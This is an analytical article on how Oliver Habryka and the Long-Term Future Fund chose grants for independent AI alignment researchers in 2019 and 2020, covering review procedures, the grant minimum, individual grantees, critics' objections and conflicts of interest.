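# Oliver Habryka's Case for Funding Independent Alignment Researchers through the Long-Term Future Fund

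## The Long-Term Future Fund and how it chose grants in early 2019

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), started in 2017, was a pooled donation fund whose managers made grants meant to improve humanity's long-run prospects, many of them for work on risks from artificial intelligence. EA Funds, the organisation that ran it, closed it in 2026 and replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund. *Effective Altruism Funds*, a donor guide from Giving What We Can, dates the change to August of that year. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, joined the LTFF's committee in late 2018. From 2019 he wrote unusually long public explanations of its grants. Many of those grants went to people outside any institution who worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He made his case for funding such people across those explanations and his replies to critics.

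EA Funds is named after effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In 2019 it was a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity registered in Britain and the United States, and the LTFF was one of its four funds. Sam Deere (2019), who led EA Funds, thought the funds best suited fairly experienced donors who were content to let a committee choose grants and could accept that some would achieve very little. In a December 2018 question-and-answer session, *What generally is your criteria for evaluating opportunities?*, one LTFF manager said that pooling donations justifies more research into each grant than a single donor's gift would. The managers recommended grants to CEA rather than paying grantees themselves. CEA's staff checked each grant for scope, serious downside risks and compliance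 with charity law, and its trustees then had to approve it.

An independent alignment researcher has no post, and so no salary, at a laboratory, university or research institute. A typical request to the LTFF in 2019 was for about $30,000, and few other funders would consider one like that. The obvious candidate was the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation with access to roughly $10 billion. *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019) announced the April 2019 round, with grant explanations by Habryka, Helen Toner, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. In the comments, Habryka put Open Philanthropy's grant-assessing staff at 15 to 20 people and its giving at $100 million a year or more. On those figures, each assessor had to place at least $5 million a year, which leaves little time for a $30,000 request from someone they don't know.

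For its first year and a half, the LTFF did not help such applicants either. Its only manager, Nick Beckstead, worked full time at Open Philanthropy. In an update quoted in *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* (Gaensbauer, 2018), Beckstead explained that he was not reviewing unsolicited proposals for new one- or two-person projects because he had no time to check whether the applicants were able and trustworthy enough to carry them out. He worried less about wasted money than about the other harm a badly vetted project could do, such as representing important ideas poorly or lingering after it had failed and keeping a better project from taking its place. He sent applicants with small projects to EA Grants, a separate CEA programme. When Gaensbauer wrote in July 2018, EA Grants was closed to applications, and the LTFF was holding more than $1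 million after making a single grant of about $14,000.

That summer, Beckstead granted all the money in the LTFF account, about $917,000, to four established organisations (Beckstead, 2018): the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does alignment research and received more than half; the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs reasoning workshops; the careers charity 80,000 Hours; and CEA itself. His writeup, *July 2018*, included a few comments on the amounts and referred readers to Open Philanthropy's pages for his opinion of each organisation. A later outside evaluation, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, describes the writeups of this period as uninformative.

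CEA then replaced the single manager with a committee of five volunteers: Matt Fallshaw as chair, Toner, Wage, Zhu and Habryka. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, alongside Jonas Vollmer. Habryka expected to spend three or four hours on the fund in an ordinary week and about fifteen in the weeks around each round. He told donors in the December 2018 session that small projects were short of funding and that he was more excited about grants to them than grants to established groups. He expected the money to be split about evenly between the two.

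EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) records more than 50 submissions from smaller projects in the committee's first round. The managers would have liked to fund about $250,000 worth of them, but had too little time to evaluate many of the promising ones. They paid out $95,500 in all, $50,000 of it to MIRI and Ought, a nonprofit working on applied alignment. The small projects they funded were a summer school, a forecasting community and an AI safety "unconference", and no grant paid an individual to do alignment research.

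### The April 2019 round

Habryka (2019), in *EA Funds*, invited applications in January for about $400,000 in grants. He wanted small teams and individuals who needed more than $10,000 but less than the roughly $100,000 at which existing grantmakers became interested. His examples included spending a few months on an open problem in AI alignment and producing a few blog posts or videos, and studying for a few months to prepare for later work.

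Then a donor unexpectedly gave about $715,000. *Major Donation*, a February 2019 notice, reported that the fund now had around $1.2 million available, more than it had given away in its history. The notice also moved the application deadline to 24 February. The fund received almost 100 applications, and its managers had about a month to review them.

Habryka told a reader who had asked about the procedure that the managers entered every application in a spreadsheet with a column for each manager and adviser. Each of them scored applications from −5 to +5, mostly without consulting the others, and abstained where they had a conflict of interest. In a series of video calls, they discussed every application that at least one person had liked and agreed who would contact references or interview the applicant. Habryka also held many one-to-one calls with applicants and other managers, some of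 them about deeper disagreements such as how much money should go to individuals. People revised their scores as they learned more. By the end, almost every successful application had at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3.

Some of the managers disliked the result. Habryka complained that the process rewarded consensus, filling the top of the list with grants that everyone thought were vaguely good but nobody was necessarily strongly excited about. Adding up scores could have this effect. For example, an application that four managers each score +1 totals 4 and ranks above one that gets +5 from one manager and −1 from the other three, which totals 2.

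In the second half of the review month, the committee therefore tried dividing up the budget instead of adding up scores. Each manager proposed one set of grants worth 15% of the budget and another worth 45%. Grants in the 15% set were made mostly on that manager's judgement, unless a colleague vetoed them. The committee then added grants from the 45% sets until the budget ran out. With five managers, the 15% sets could cover up to three quarters of the budget, so one person's strong conviction now carried a lot of weight. Fifteen per cent of the total the committee eventually recommended is about $138,000, enough for four researchers at $30,000 each.

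The committee adopted the budget shares, but Habryka reported that the two methods gave nearly the same list. Switching to budget shares added one grant and removed another. This is only weak evidence that the choice of method matters little, because the same five people had spent weeks discussing the applications and adjusting their views before they switched. Still, the change of rules cannot explain why so many individuals received money in April 2019.

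Habryka also listed the common reasons for turning applications down. Some plans looked likely to fail, often because the applicant proposed something very ambitious with very few resources, or had a track record that he thought too weak for the task. Some carried risks the applicant had not considered. He could not understand some applications, and others had little to do with the fund's purpose. Some seemed good, but he did not have time to assess the applicant. He estimated that vetting an unknown applicant took at least five hours and often ten, for interviews, references and a closer look at the plan, and he expected the average grant to do net harm if nobody did this work. He estimated that vetting the whole pool without relying on what the managers already knew about people would have added 250 to 500 hours to a round that already took the committee about 80 hours in overhead.

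### Where the money went

The committee recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. CEA did not fund two of them, worth $20,000 and $28,000, and private donors paid for both. The final list in EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) contains the other 21 grants, worth $875,150.

Five of the 21 grants went to individuals for alignment research or for study leading to it. The manager most in favour of a grant usually wrote the explanation, and Zhu wrote it for three of these five.

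| Recipient | Amount | Project | Writeup by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | $30,000 | Thesis work on limiting an AI system's side effects and keeping it correctable | Habryka |
| Orpheus Lummis | $10,000 | Study of current AI techniques and AI safety before a doctorate | Habryka |
| Nikhil Kunapuli | $30,000 | Safe exploration and robustness, studied in biological systems | Zhu |
| Anand Srinivasan | $30,000 | A formal account of what a given AI system can and cannot represent | Zhu |
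| David Girardo | $30,000 | Mathematical foundations for how minds form values and abstractions | Zhu |

Together they received $130,000, about 15% of the money paid out. Habryka's two account for $40,000, less than 5%. Turner was a doctoral student on a teaching assistantship, so he was not strictly independent; the grant was meant to free his time for alignment work. A looser definition would include Tegan McCaslin, who received $30,000 for solo research on AI forecasting and strategy, and raise the share to about 18%.

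The fund gave $250,000, or 29% of the round, in unrestricted donations to CFAR, MIRI and Ought. CFAR's $150,000 was more than the five individuals received combined. Three forecasting projects received another $167,000. The remaining ten grants paid for a range of projects, including a biosecurity summit, a community centre in Moscow and YouTube videos on alignment. Independent alignment research was thus a minor part of the round by value, though the fund had paid for none under Beckstead.

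In June 2019 the fund reopened applications on a rolling basis, with answers every three or four months. The managers again invited individuals and small teams to apply for grants of $10,000 to roughly $100,000. After the April round, CEA had clarified what it could pay an individual to do. It could fund research projects and self-study if the skills were directly useful to the community, but not personal development without such a use, because a grant had to benefit the public more than the recipient. Applicants could submit several possible projects, but CEA was unlikely to fund a list, so the fund would have to choose one. This was awkward for researchers who did not yet know which idea would work.

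### The $10,000 minimum

The $10,000 minimum mattered for this group because a few months of living costs can come to less than that. Habryka listed requests below the minimum as one of the reasons for rejections in April. One reader replied that the rule would push people to inflate their requests, and found it odd that $10,000 was easier to get than $1,000.

Habryka's defence was that every grant cost CEA about $2,000 to process. He assumed that one full-time employee and half of another handled the grants, that each could have earned about $150,000 elsewhere, and that each lost about 30% of a $60,000 CEA salary to tax. That comes to $168,000 per full-time position, or $252,000 a year for one and a half. With fewer than 100 grants a year, he put the average at between $2,000 and $3,000 per grant. He guessed that an additional grant would cost perhaps half the average.

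One commenter pointed out that the estimate implied 12 to 24 hours of staff time for each additional grant, which seemed a lot for handling bank details and bookkeeping. Another objected to counting all of a forgone salary as a loss to the cause, when only the part the person would have donated was lost. Counting 10% of the $150,000 plus the $60,000 that CEA paid gives $112,500 a year, or a little over $1,100 per grant at 100 grants. Habryka still preferred to count all the money that reached people committed to the cause, but he conceded some errors and lowered his figure.

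A further objection accepted his $2,000 figure for processing a grant but denied that it justified the $10,000 minimum. A grant is worth making if its benefit exceeds the money paid out plus the cost of processing it. If some opportunities are far better than others, as effective altruists generally believe, a $5,000 grant might do $50,000 worth of good, which would easily justify $2,000 of staff time. By this argument, processing costs could support a minimum of about $2,000 at most. Another commenter worried that if managers weighed the overhead case by case, applicants who were already hard to evaluate would lose out further. The objector replied that managers could add a flat $2,000 to the cost of every grant. That answer seems sufficient, since a flat charge would still give very good small applications a chance, which a $10,000 minimum does not.

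The estimate had fallen further by December 2019, when Habryka thought the overhead was nearer $1,000 and Deere, who had CEA's figures, put it at about $750 (some $90,000 in staff costs spread over about 120 grants). The managers also donated their time, which Deere valued at $2,000 to $4,000 per recommendation for a committee of four. Including that time, a $5,000 grant would have used between $2,750 and $4,750 of other people's work, so the case for a minimum grant size was stronger than CEA's paperwork alone would suggest. *Long-Term Future Fund and EA Meta Fund applications open until June 12th* (2020) announced that EA Funds had cut the minimum to $5,000.

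## Habryka's reasons for funding individuals, 2019 to 2020

Habryka explained his reasons for funding individuals grant by grant and never published a list of criteria. In April 2019 he warned readers that he was describing what had actually persuaded him, even though some grants had other justifications that were easier to defend in public. He worked on the April and August 2019 explanations with Ben Pace, a colleague at LessWrong. They discussed the grants, split the drafting, and revised the texts until they matched Habryka's thinking.

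### Alex Turner's method and Alex Turner's topic

Turner, the doctoral student in the April round, worked on impact measures, which are formulas for how much an AI system changes its surroundings. Designers can use them to penalise large changes. Turner suggested that with a good impact measure, a system built to make as many paperclips as possible would make only a few thousand.

In his April 2019 writeup for EA Funds, Habryka praised how Turner worked. Turner had reviewed many mathematics textbooks on LessWrong and asked readers what to study. He had started on parts of the alignment problem long before finishing the reading people usually recommend as preparation. He wrote up his ideas clearly, asked for criticism early, and soon had new results and a collaboration with DeepMind's safety team. Habryka wanted many more people to enter the field this way.

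Habryka thought Turner's topic, impact measures, was very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems of alignment, and several researchers he had talked to agreed. He asked readers to treat the grant as an endorsement of Turner's process and not of the research direction.

Turner's research direction still mattered to the decision. Habryka recommended the grant only after talking to other alignment researchers he trusted who were excited about Turner's work. He thought he would otherwise have turned it down or at least offered less. He feared that funding a weak idea could draw attention away from better ones and bring dubious philosophical assumptions into the field, and that Turner's skill at clear public writing would, if anything, make this worse. Habryka said he deferred to the other researchers because he spent too little time on alignment research to put much weight on his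 own opinion.

But the researchers he consulted disagreed with each other, and he did not explain why he gave the enthusiasts more weight than the sceptics. He came closer to a reason in his write-up of Turner's second grant in the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020). There he argued that a promising approach many people doubt is generally more valuable to pursue than one already known to be good, because other people are less likely to pursue it. That is true of neglected good ideas, but people also doubt bad ideas. Habryka therefore needed a separate reason to call an approach promising, and in 2019 that reason was the enthusiasts' opinion.

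The second grant, also for $30,000, was made in January 2020 and covered living costs and tuition while Turner studied when and why AI designs seek power over their environment. By then Habryka had been following the work closely and was more confident that Turner understood the philosophical problems with impact measures. He was still sceptical that impact measures would produce useful insights, but less so than before. Several people had told him that Turner's work had changed how they thought about alignment. He also praised the effort Turner put into explaining ideas, since badly explained results leave later researchers with extra work.

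### Lummis, McCaslin and Flexman

Orpheus Lummis asked for $10,000 to study before starting a doctorate in machine learning. The plan included studying textbooks, coding well-known learning algorithms from scratch, and making a public index of AI safety papers. Habryka felt less confident about this grant than about any other he recommended that round. He did not know Lummis well, had not looked into the favourable reviews he had heard, and had seen no clear evidence that Lummis had good judgement. But people had spoken well of the AI safety unconference that Lummis ran with an earlier grant from the fund. Habryka also believed that newcomers on a conventional academic path especially need time to study, because otherwise they may go straight into making AI more capable. He thought such work generally does harm even when the researcher cares about safety.

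Habryka accepted less checking in this case because the sum was the smallest of the round and serious harm looked unlikely. This qualifies his estimate that the average grant would do net harm without five to ten hours of vetting. Someone who spends a few months on textbooks can waste the money but can't do much damage with it, unlike someone who organises a residential camp or speaks for the field.

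Tegan McCaslin's $30,000 grant was for forecasting how AI might develop and working out what to do about it, a field related to alignment. She had recently left AI Impacts, which studies such questions, and was looking for a new position. Habryka had read a little of her work and found it promising, but said this was not why he recommended the grant.

One of Habryka's reasons was that helping a person who has already shown skill and earned trust to find a better position takes fewer resources than finding someone new. He credited the idea to advice that Y Combinator, a startup investor, gives companies. He thought an equally able outsider would need a few years to understand the community and earn its trust. His other reason was that people had too little runway, the time a person can go on working before their money runs out. Organisations working on existential risk had paid low salaries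 for years, so people who left a job that had not worked out had little saved and had to put short-term income ahead of learning, research and trial periods with other employers.

The runway argument hardly depends on the project, so it could justify supporting almost any trusted person between jobs until they found one. Habryka limited it by saying that if McCaslin applied again in six months for solo research, he would spend much more time reading her output and would want to know how she had chosen her questions and exactly how they related to forecasting AI progress.

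She applied again and received $40,000 in November 2019. In *Long-Term Future Fund*, his post on that round, Habryka reported that she had since worked with researchers he trusted, who spoke well of her. She had also sent two early drafts, one comparing evolution with the training of deep learning systems and another on forecasting technology ten or more years ahead. He judged both promising. This was a harder test than the first because her research now counted. He did not revisit how she had chosen her topics.

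Connor Flexman's $20,000 grant was less related to alignment. It funded him to work with John Salvatier on how experts in different fields could pass on their skills. Habryka first listed his hesitations: he was the committee member mainly responsible for the recommendation, he and Flexman lived in the same group house, and he had seen no concrete evidence of Flexman's competence that an outsider could verify. He recommended the grant because Salvatier, whose work he admired, strongly supported it, and because he thought Flexman could become an excellent generalist researcher, and he considered such researchers scarce.

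Salvatier had asked for money to hire Flexman. Habryka suggested paying Flexman directly, so that he could change projects if the collaboration did not suit him. When a reader asked about Flexman's record, Habryka replied in the comments on *Long-Term Future Fund* that Flexman had run a small hedge fund profitably, done research at Brown University and scored well in forecasting tournaments. If the work with Salvatier failed, one alternative was a study of historical social movements. As with Lummis, Habryka thought significant harm was very unlikely and saw some chance of a large benefit.

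### The argument from heavy tails

Habryka made his most general argument about where to put money when explaining the $50,000 grant to MIRI. He expected the impact of causes, people and projects to follow a heavy-tailed distribution, probably a log-normal one, in which most achieve little and a few account for much of the total. He also thought that much of a project's value comes from things that stay the same as it grows, such as its staff and its choice of problem. The best projects are therefore usually still worth funding even when they already have a fair amount of money.

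This is an argument for giving more to the few best recipients. By itself it gives no support to small grants for many unproven people. Habryka attached three caveats:

- The argument helps only if funders can tell in advance who belongs in the top group, and he had trouble putting bounds on his own uncertainty about that.
- If an organisation must work for years before anyone can judge it, funders should back a broad range in order to learn.
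- A very large sum can harm the recipient or the field around it, for example by causing an organisation to hire too fast.

He ended up unsure whether MIRI should have received more.

The caveat about learning is the one that favours small grants. Suppose 100 unproven researchers each ask for $30,000, and one of them would do work worth $10 million while the other 99 would achieve nothing. A funder choosing at random would get $100,000 of expected value from each grant, so the grants would be worthwhile even if nobody could identify the best person. If that person's work were worth only $2 million, each $30,000 grant would return $20,000 on average, and the funder would have to pick the best person at one and a half times the rate of chance to break even. The case for small grants therefore depends partly on the size of the rare successes, which nobody in 2019 could measure.

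The argument also assumes that failed grants do no harm. In the $10 million example, an average harm of a little over $70,000 per failed grant would cancel the gain. Habryka's concern with downside risk is therefore consistent with his view that impact is heavy-tailed, which justifies tolerating wasted money but not damage. Heavy tails also make the policy hard to judge by its results. If one grant in 100 succeeds, a funder who makes five has about a 5% chance of seeing a success.

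A funder can concentrate less money on an individual than on an organisation, since one researcher cannot use ten salaries. A funder who finds an exceptional researcher can mostly only fund that person again, as the LTFF did with Turner.

In the comments on the April round, Habryka applied the idea directly to people, writing that the best people tend to contribute far more to intellectual progress than everyone else. He was defending a grant to give copies of a novel to mathematics olympiad contestants. A few months later, he offered olympiad results as one way to identify the best people.

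### Alex Zhu's reasons

Zhu gave far fewer reasons for funding the other three alignment researchers in the April round. He described the work of Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo as "deconfusion" research, which tries to clear up basic concepts before anyone builds on them. He gave the same two reasons for each of them, in nearly the same words: the research directions were promising, and he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with them.

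He added that Kunapuli had spent a summer at the New England Complex Systems Institute and had left an AI hardware startup he had co-founded because he thought AI safety was more urgent. Srinivasan had been chief technology officer of a software company he co-founded with Zhu. For Girardo, Zhu cited a recommendation from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher at MIRI.

Zhu endorsed all three people's research directions and recorded no doubts about any of them, whereas Habryka had declined to endorse Turner's. A donor could read Turner's textbook reviews and form an opinion, but could not check what Zhu learned in conversation or much of what Habryka knew about Flexman. However, Zhu arranged for MIRI researchers to assess all three people's work, while Habryka named no assessor for Turner.

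### The later rounds

The table lists the grants to individuals for alignment research, or for study leading to it, from August 2019 to April 2020.

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Writeup by | Main evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Lynn | $23,000 | August 2019 | Zhu, with comments by Habryka | Olympiad results, volunteer work, acquaintance |
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | $30,000 | August 2019 | Zhu | Internship offer from MIRI, conversation |
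| Alexander Siegenfeld | $20,000 | August 2019 | Zhu | Acquaintance, a MIRI researcher's recommendation |
| Joar Skalse | $10,000 | August 2019 | Habryka | A paper he co-wrote |
| Daniel Demski | $30,000 | November 2019 | Habryka | Testimonials from researchers |
| John Wentworth | $30,000 | November 2019 | Habryka | Testimonials, public posts |
| Vojtěch Kovařík | $43,000 | November 2019 | Habryka | A good report from an internship |
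| Joe Collman | $10,000 | November 2019 | Habryka | Referrals, trust in his adviser |
| Alex Turner | $30,000 | January 2020 | Habryka | Work since the first grant, researchers' opinions |
| Sofia Jativa Vega | $7,700 | April 2020 | Habryka | Trust in her collaborator |
| Tushant Jha | $40,000 | April 2020 | Habryka | References, a few conversations |
| Vincent Luczkow | $10,000 | April 2020 | Adam Gleave | Place at a leading AI institute, references |
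| Dan Hendrycks | $55,000 | April 2020 | Adam Gleave | Earlier benchmarks |

Habryka wrote up eight of these grants, worth about $201,000, against two worth $40,000 in April 2019.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), Zhu, not Habryka, made the case for funding Lynn, Gietelink Oldenziel and Siegenfeld. Zhu thought Lynn would do more good by spending a year on programming, neuroscience and game theory than by finishing an undergraduate degree, though he was not yet clear what projects would follow. Gietelink Oldenziel planned to apply abstract mathematics to self-reference, and Siegenfeld, a physics student at MIT, wanted better ways to analyse complex systems at different scales.

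Habryka commented only on Lynn, who was living with Zhu when the fund made the grant. They lived together for about six weeks in all. He called success in mathematics olympiads one of the best available predictors of progress on core problems in AI safety. If he is right, olympiad results would help to find the best people early, but he gave no data to support the claim.

His own alignment grant that round went to Skalse, an Oxford undergraduate who wanted to improve his machine learning skills. Skalse had co-written a paper on mesa-optimisers, which are trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the one their designers intended. Habryka thought the paper was probably the second most important piece of writing on alignment from the previous twelve months. He considered this kind of conceptual work the most important type of alignment research, and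 most wanted to fund it. Unlike with Turner, he liked both the person's work and the direction, although he did not know exactly what Skalse had contributed to the paper.

Habryka applied the Turner distinction outside alignment when he recommended $30,000 for David Manheim, who proposed to study how companies and governments might behave as AI grew more powerful. Habryka was not excited by the project, but he trusted Manheim's judgement and told him to work on whatever he thought best. He said he probably would not have recommended the grant without Manheim's habit of reasoning in public. In the same writeup, he refused to defer to specialists in biological risk because they kept so much of their reasoning secret that outsiders could not evaluate it.

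Habryka had no such difficulty with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. Sören Mindermann received $36,982 to supplement a doctoral stipend of £15,000 a year while he worked on AI strategy with a co-supervisor there. Habryka was not very excited about the co-supervisor's team but trusted several FHI researchers. He also thought low pay forced people working on existential risk into serious compromises.

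Habryka addressed whether grantees would do the work anyway when he discussed a $20,000 grant to Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a fiction writer who had already written 1.2 million words without a grant. He argued that funders should not refuse to pay people merely because they would work for free, since the prospect of reward helps motivate others to try something similar. He also expected full-time work to be better than spare-time work, especially in tedious parts such as editing.

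In the August writeups, Habryka also explained that he could choose only among the people who applied, and that he had many ideas for projects he would rather have funded. He often supported an applicant because almost nobody else was trying that type of work and the plan met a moderate standard of quality. He estimated very roughly that the August grants were 25% less cost-effective than the April ones.

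In November 2019 Habryka wrote all the explanations himself, though some were closer to the whole committee's view than usual. They were much shorter because the managers had little time. Demski's grant was for agent foundations, which tries to define a rational agent in basic mathematical terms. He planned to assume only that an agent has preferences among its actions in each possible world, and to express these as numerical utilities using the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for consistent choice. He would then combine the worlds by favouring any change that is better in some worlds and worse in none. From this, a version of a result called the complete class theorem would yield both the agent's probabilities and its overall utilities. Demski expected the theorem to make at least one axiom unnecessary.

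Habryka quoted this plan without assessing it. He relied on several researchers who were excited about Demski's ideas, and on people at MIRI who had worked with Demski at its summer programmes. Wentworth, who was building a theory of abstraction, had similar testimonials and had also posted his ideas on the AI Alignment Forum, where leading researchers engaged with them. Habryka named that as one of the main reasons for the grant, so Wentworth's case is the closest to Turner's.

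Habryka's trust was less direct in the case of Collman, who wanted to study debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a human can judge between them. Habryka recommended the grant mostly because of referrals and his trust in the adviser, David Krueger. That trust came largely from Krueger's collaborations with other people Habryka trusted.

A commenter on the November post asked who should fund small and medium-sized organisations. Habryka repeated his view that small projects were particularly short of money, and said he wanted the LTFF to support new ones until they had achieved enough for larger funders to evaluate them. The commenter replied that paying an organisation to hire a researcher was generally better than paying an individual, because the researcher then benefits from mentoring and the organisation's reputation. Habryka agreed that medium-sized organisations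 were valuable, but said that few had applied.

Habryka's explanations became even shorter in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020), as the pandemic disrupted his plans and he cut back his time on the fund. Jativa Vega, a neuroscientist, wanted to work with FHI's Stuart Armstrong on inferring people's mental models from their behaviour. Habryka disagreed with much of Armstrong's agenda but trusted his methods and judgement, a distinction he had also made about Turner. Jha planned to visit several research organisations while working on alignment and long-term strategy. Habryka said he recommended Jha's $40,000 grant mostly because of strong references, and acknowledged that Jha had produced little public work. Eight months earlier, Manheim would probably not have received his grant without public work.

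Gleave, a doctoral student at Berkeley who was on trial as a fund manager, used some of the same arguments. He justified Luczkow's grant by citing the low pay of doctoral students in Montreal, the small downside and the significant chance of a larger benefit. For Hendrycks, who was building a test of how well language models predict human moral judgements, he noted that most benchmarks have little influence but a few have a great deal. Gleave was less keen on independent research itself. When he renewed Collman's funding with $25,000 later in 2020, he wrote that he applied "a fairly high bar" because he believed most people do better work inside a research organisation. Collman had met that bar by making progress on his own and starting a collaboration with Beth Barnes at OpenAI.

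## Objections to the 2019 grants, Habryka's answers and how the grantees did

Readers posted more than 180 comments on the April 2019 post *Long-Term Future Fund*, and Habryka answered many of the critical ones. One commenter who read the thread counted four grants, totaling $138,000, that several people had challenged: $28,000 for copies of a novel, $70,000 for the forecasting site Metaculus, and $40,000 in total for two people who seemed to have no specific project. None of the four paid for alignment research. One commenter doubted one of the five alignment grants, Kunapuli's, in a single line. But most of the complaints were about how the committee judged people and evidence, so they apply to the alignment grants too.

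### Evidence that outsiders could check

The novel was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction that tries to teach scientific reasoning. Mikhail Yagudin wanted to give it to about 650 mathematics olympiad contestants. One critic argued that effective altruists promise evidence and careful analysis, and that a grant without data needs very strong reasoning. The critic found neither data nor such reasoning here, since cheaper books about effective altruism existed and a recorded talk by the philosopher Peter Singer was free.

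Habryka replied that the olympiad organisers liked this particular book, and that he did not want to recruit school students into a movement. He also argued more generally that grantmakers should fund whatever they believe will do the most good, even when some of their reasons are hard to convey, and should then work hard to explain those reasons and seek out counterarguments. He did not expect his explanation to convince a complete outsider.

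The principle matters more for alignment research than for novels, because nobody had data in 2019 on whether a new theory of abstraction would make AI safer. A fund that insisted on such data could have supported very little of this work. But donors cannot tell a manager with good judgement from a confident one with bad judgement until somebody checks the results. Habryka's position therefore required the fund to follow up on its grants, which it hardly did.

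A commenter supplied some data for one of Habryka's premises, that olympiads identify exceptional people. Agarwal and Gaule (2018) found that gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as PhD graduates of the top ten American mathematics programmes. The difference is large, but the study covers gold medallists and mathematics, and Habryka was making a claim about AI safety.

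CEA never approved or rejected this grant. Habryka later explained that Yagudin needed the money before CEA could finish its checks, so a private donor paid.

### Applicants nobody on the committee knew

One reader wanted a fund where living near a grantmaker, or otherwise knowing one, was not key to getting a grant. Habryka answered that he had never dealt directly with roughly six of the 14 recipients he wrote about. But most applicants shared an acquaintance with someone on the committee, and referrals from trusted people counted for a lot. The economist Tyler Cowen referred one applicant. Habryka counted this in the applicant's favour, but not heavily, because he did not know how freely Cowen gave referrals.

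Another commenter suspected that grantmakers got to know applicants at parties. Habryka said he hardly went to any and knew people from working with them. He said he learned more from working on a problem with someone for a few hours than from an interview in which the applicant was trying to look good. He is probably right about interviews, but a capable person outside these professional circles can't offer that kind of evidence, which was the original complaint.

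Habryka's main answer was about the time needed to vet strangers. He estimated five to ten extra hours for each one, and 250 to 500 hours for the whole pool of 100 applications. At that rate, 100 applications would actually take 500 to 1,000 hours. His total is correct for 50 applications, roughly the number he expected to remain after a first sift, but he treated the sift as a reason to halve that total. That would leave 125 to 250 hours, or two and a half to five hours per remaining application.

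The fund could have afforded the 250 to 500 hours of extra vetting. Habryka had assumed that a full-time CEA post would cost $168,000 a year. That is about $84 an hour, so the vetting would have cost $21,000 to $42,000, or between 2% and 5% of the money the committee recommended. One commenter suggested spending about 5% of the fund on staff, including a permanent secretariat to handle administration, chase missing information, remove unsuitable applications and perhaps send applicants brief feedback.

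Habryka thought very few people had both a record of good judgement in this field and no other full-time job, so he expected grant decisions to get much worse if the fund required managers to work full time. He was more open to hiring a part-time assistant for interviews and background research, but did not know who would manage that person. This proposal fits his account of the problem better than the others do, because an assistant can collect references without making the final decisions.

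A critic replied that if CEA could not find two people to work for a month on distributing nearly $1 million, perhaps the fund should distribute less. Habryka objected that other funders had even fewer staff relative to the money they gave, and that the LTFF assessed grants more thoroughly per dollar than almost any of them. His own figures do not support the second claim. He estimated that the charity evaluator GiveWell had about ten assessors for $20 million a year, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative two for $5 million. At 2,000 working hours a year per person, that is one hour per $1,000 for GiveWell and one per $1,250 for the Initiative. If all five LTFF managers worked fifteen hours a week on the April round for four weeks, they spent one hour per $3,100, approximately. He also believed that the managers' judgement and background knowledge made each hour more productive, which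 may be true, but donors could not check it.

Other critics proposed blind review, in which managers would judge proposals, or score answers about past achievements, without knowing who wrote them. This would prevent favouritism, but it would also hide most of what Habryka looked for. A committee reading Turner's proposal blind would have seen the topic, which Habryka doubted, but not the public record of how Turner worked. An applicant from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute suggested peer review by outside specialists, which would not have that drawback.

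Habryka's claim that unvetted grants would do harm on average is the weakest part of his answer. He offered no evidence for it, and he had relaxed the vetting for Lummis because a small study grant could do little damage. The fund could have treated strangers with similar plans the same way.

### Money for friends and colleagues

Lauren Lee, a former CFAR instructor, applied for money to develop projects on preventing burnout and improving productivity among people working on existential risk. The committee recommended $20,000. One commenter called this a sinecure for somebody in the community. Another argued that a fund can reasonably back newcomers on promise but should expect more concrete results from someone who has already worked in the field for two years. The planned work also looked much like CFAR's, and the commenter believed that organisations had a history of holding members of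 the Bay Area community to a lower standard.

Habryka had written that he did not know Lee well enough to evaluate the work and relied partly on good reviews from people he trusted. He also made the same runway argument for Lee as for McCaslin. He was unlikely to recommend a renewal without an exciting new project.

CEA rejected the grant as outside the fund's historical scope. According to Habryka, it was the only LTFF recommendation CEA had rejected by the end of 2019. CEA did not say whether the committee had favoured an insider, so its decision does not settle the dispute. The critics had a point about the runway argument in general, because it helps only people the managers already trust and not an equally able stranger with no savings.

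One commenter suggested the EA Hotel in Blackpool as a cheaper way to provide runway. The hotel gave free rooms to people working on effective altruist projects, at a cost of about $7,500 per person per year, so Lee's $20,000 would have kept someone there for more than two and a half years. Habryka was fairly positive about the hotel too, and thought he would probably recommend a grant to it in a later round.

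Several managers also had personal ties to the people they funded. Flexman was Habryka's housemate, and Srinivasan was Zhu's former business partner. The committee also recommended $150,000 for CFAR, which technically employed Habryka because it provided operational support to LessWrong. He disclosed this in an edit to the post. He said he felt free to criticise CFAR, though slightly less free to criticise individuals who worked one floor away. His explanation of the grant contains a good deal of criticism, including doubts about whether CFAR could keep up its quality after most of its founding staff had left. In the August 2019 round, Zhu disclosed a friendship or shared housing with three of the four recipients he wrote about.

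A reader of the August grants asked how the managers dealt with such conflicts. Habryka described an informal procedure. The manager concerned, or a colleague who suspected a conflict, wrote a note beside the application in the shared spreadsheet. The others decided whether that manager should withdraw from voting. If the manager's vote affected the outcome, the published explanation disclosed the conflict, and sometimes a colleague with less of a conflict added a second assessment. Any manager could veto any grant. The fund had no exact definition of a conflict, and CEA was drafting stricter rules for managers who recommended their own organisations.

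The reader found this reassuring and wished the post had included it. But the colleagues had so far always agreed with the manager's own view on whether to withdraw, so it is hard to know how strict they were. A veto also helps only if someone else knows enough to object, and when a manager recommends a housemate, that manager may be the only one who knows the applicant well. One commenter in April had suggested that managers recuse themselves from grants to friends. In such a small field, recusal would lose useful information, and a second written assessment seems a better compromise. Habryka wrote one for Lynn's grant, although he also knew Lynn.

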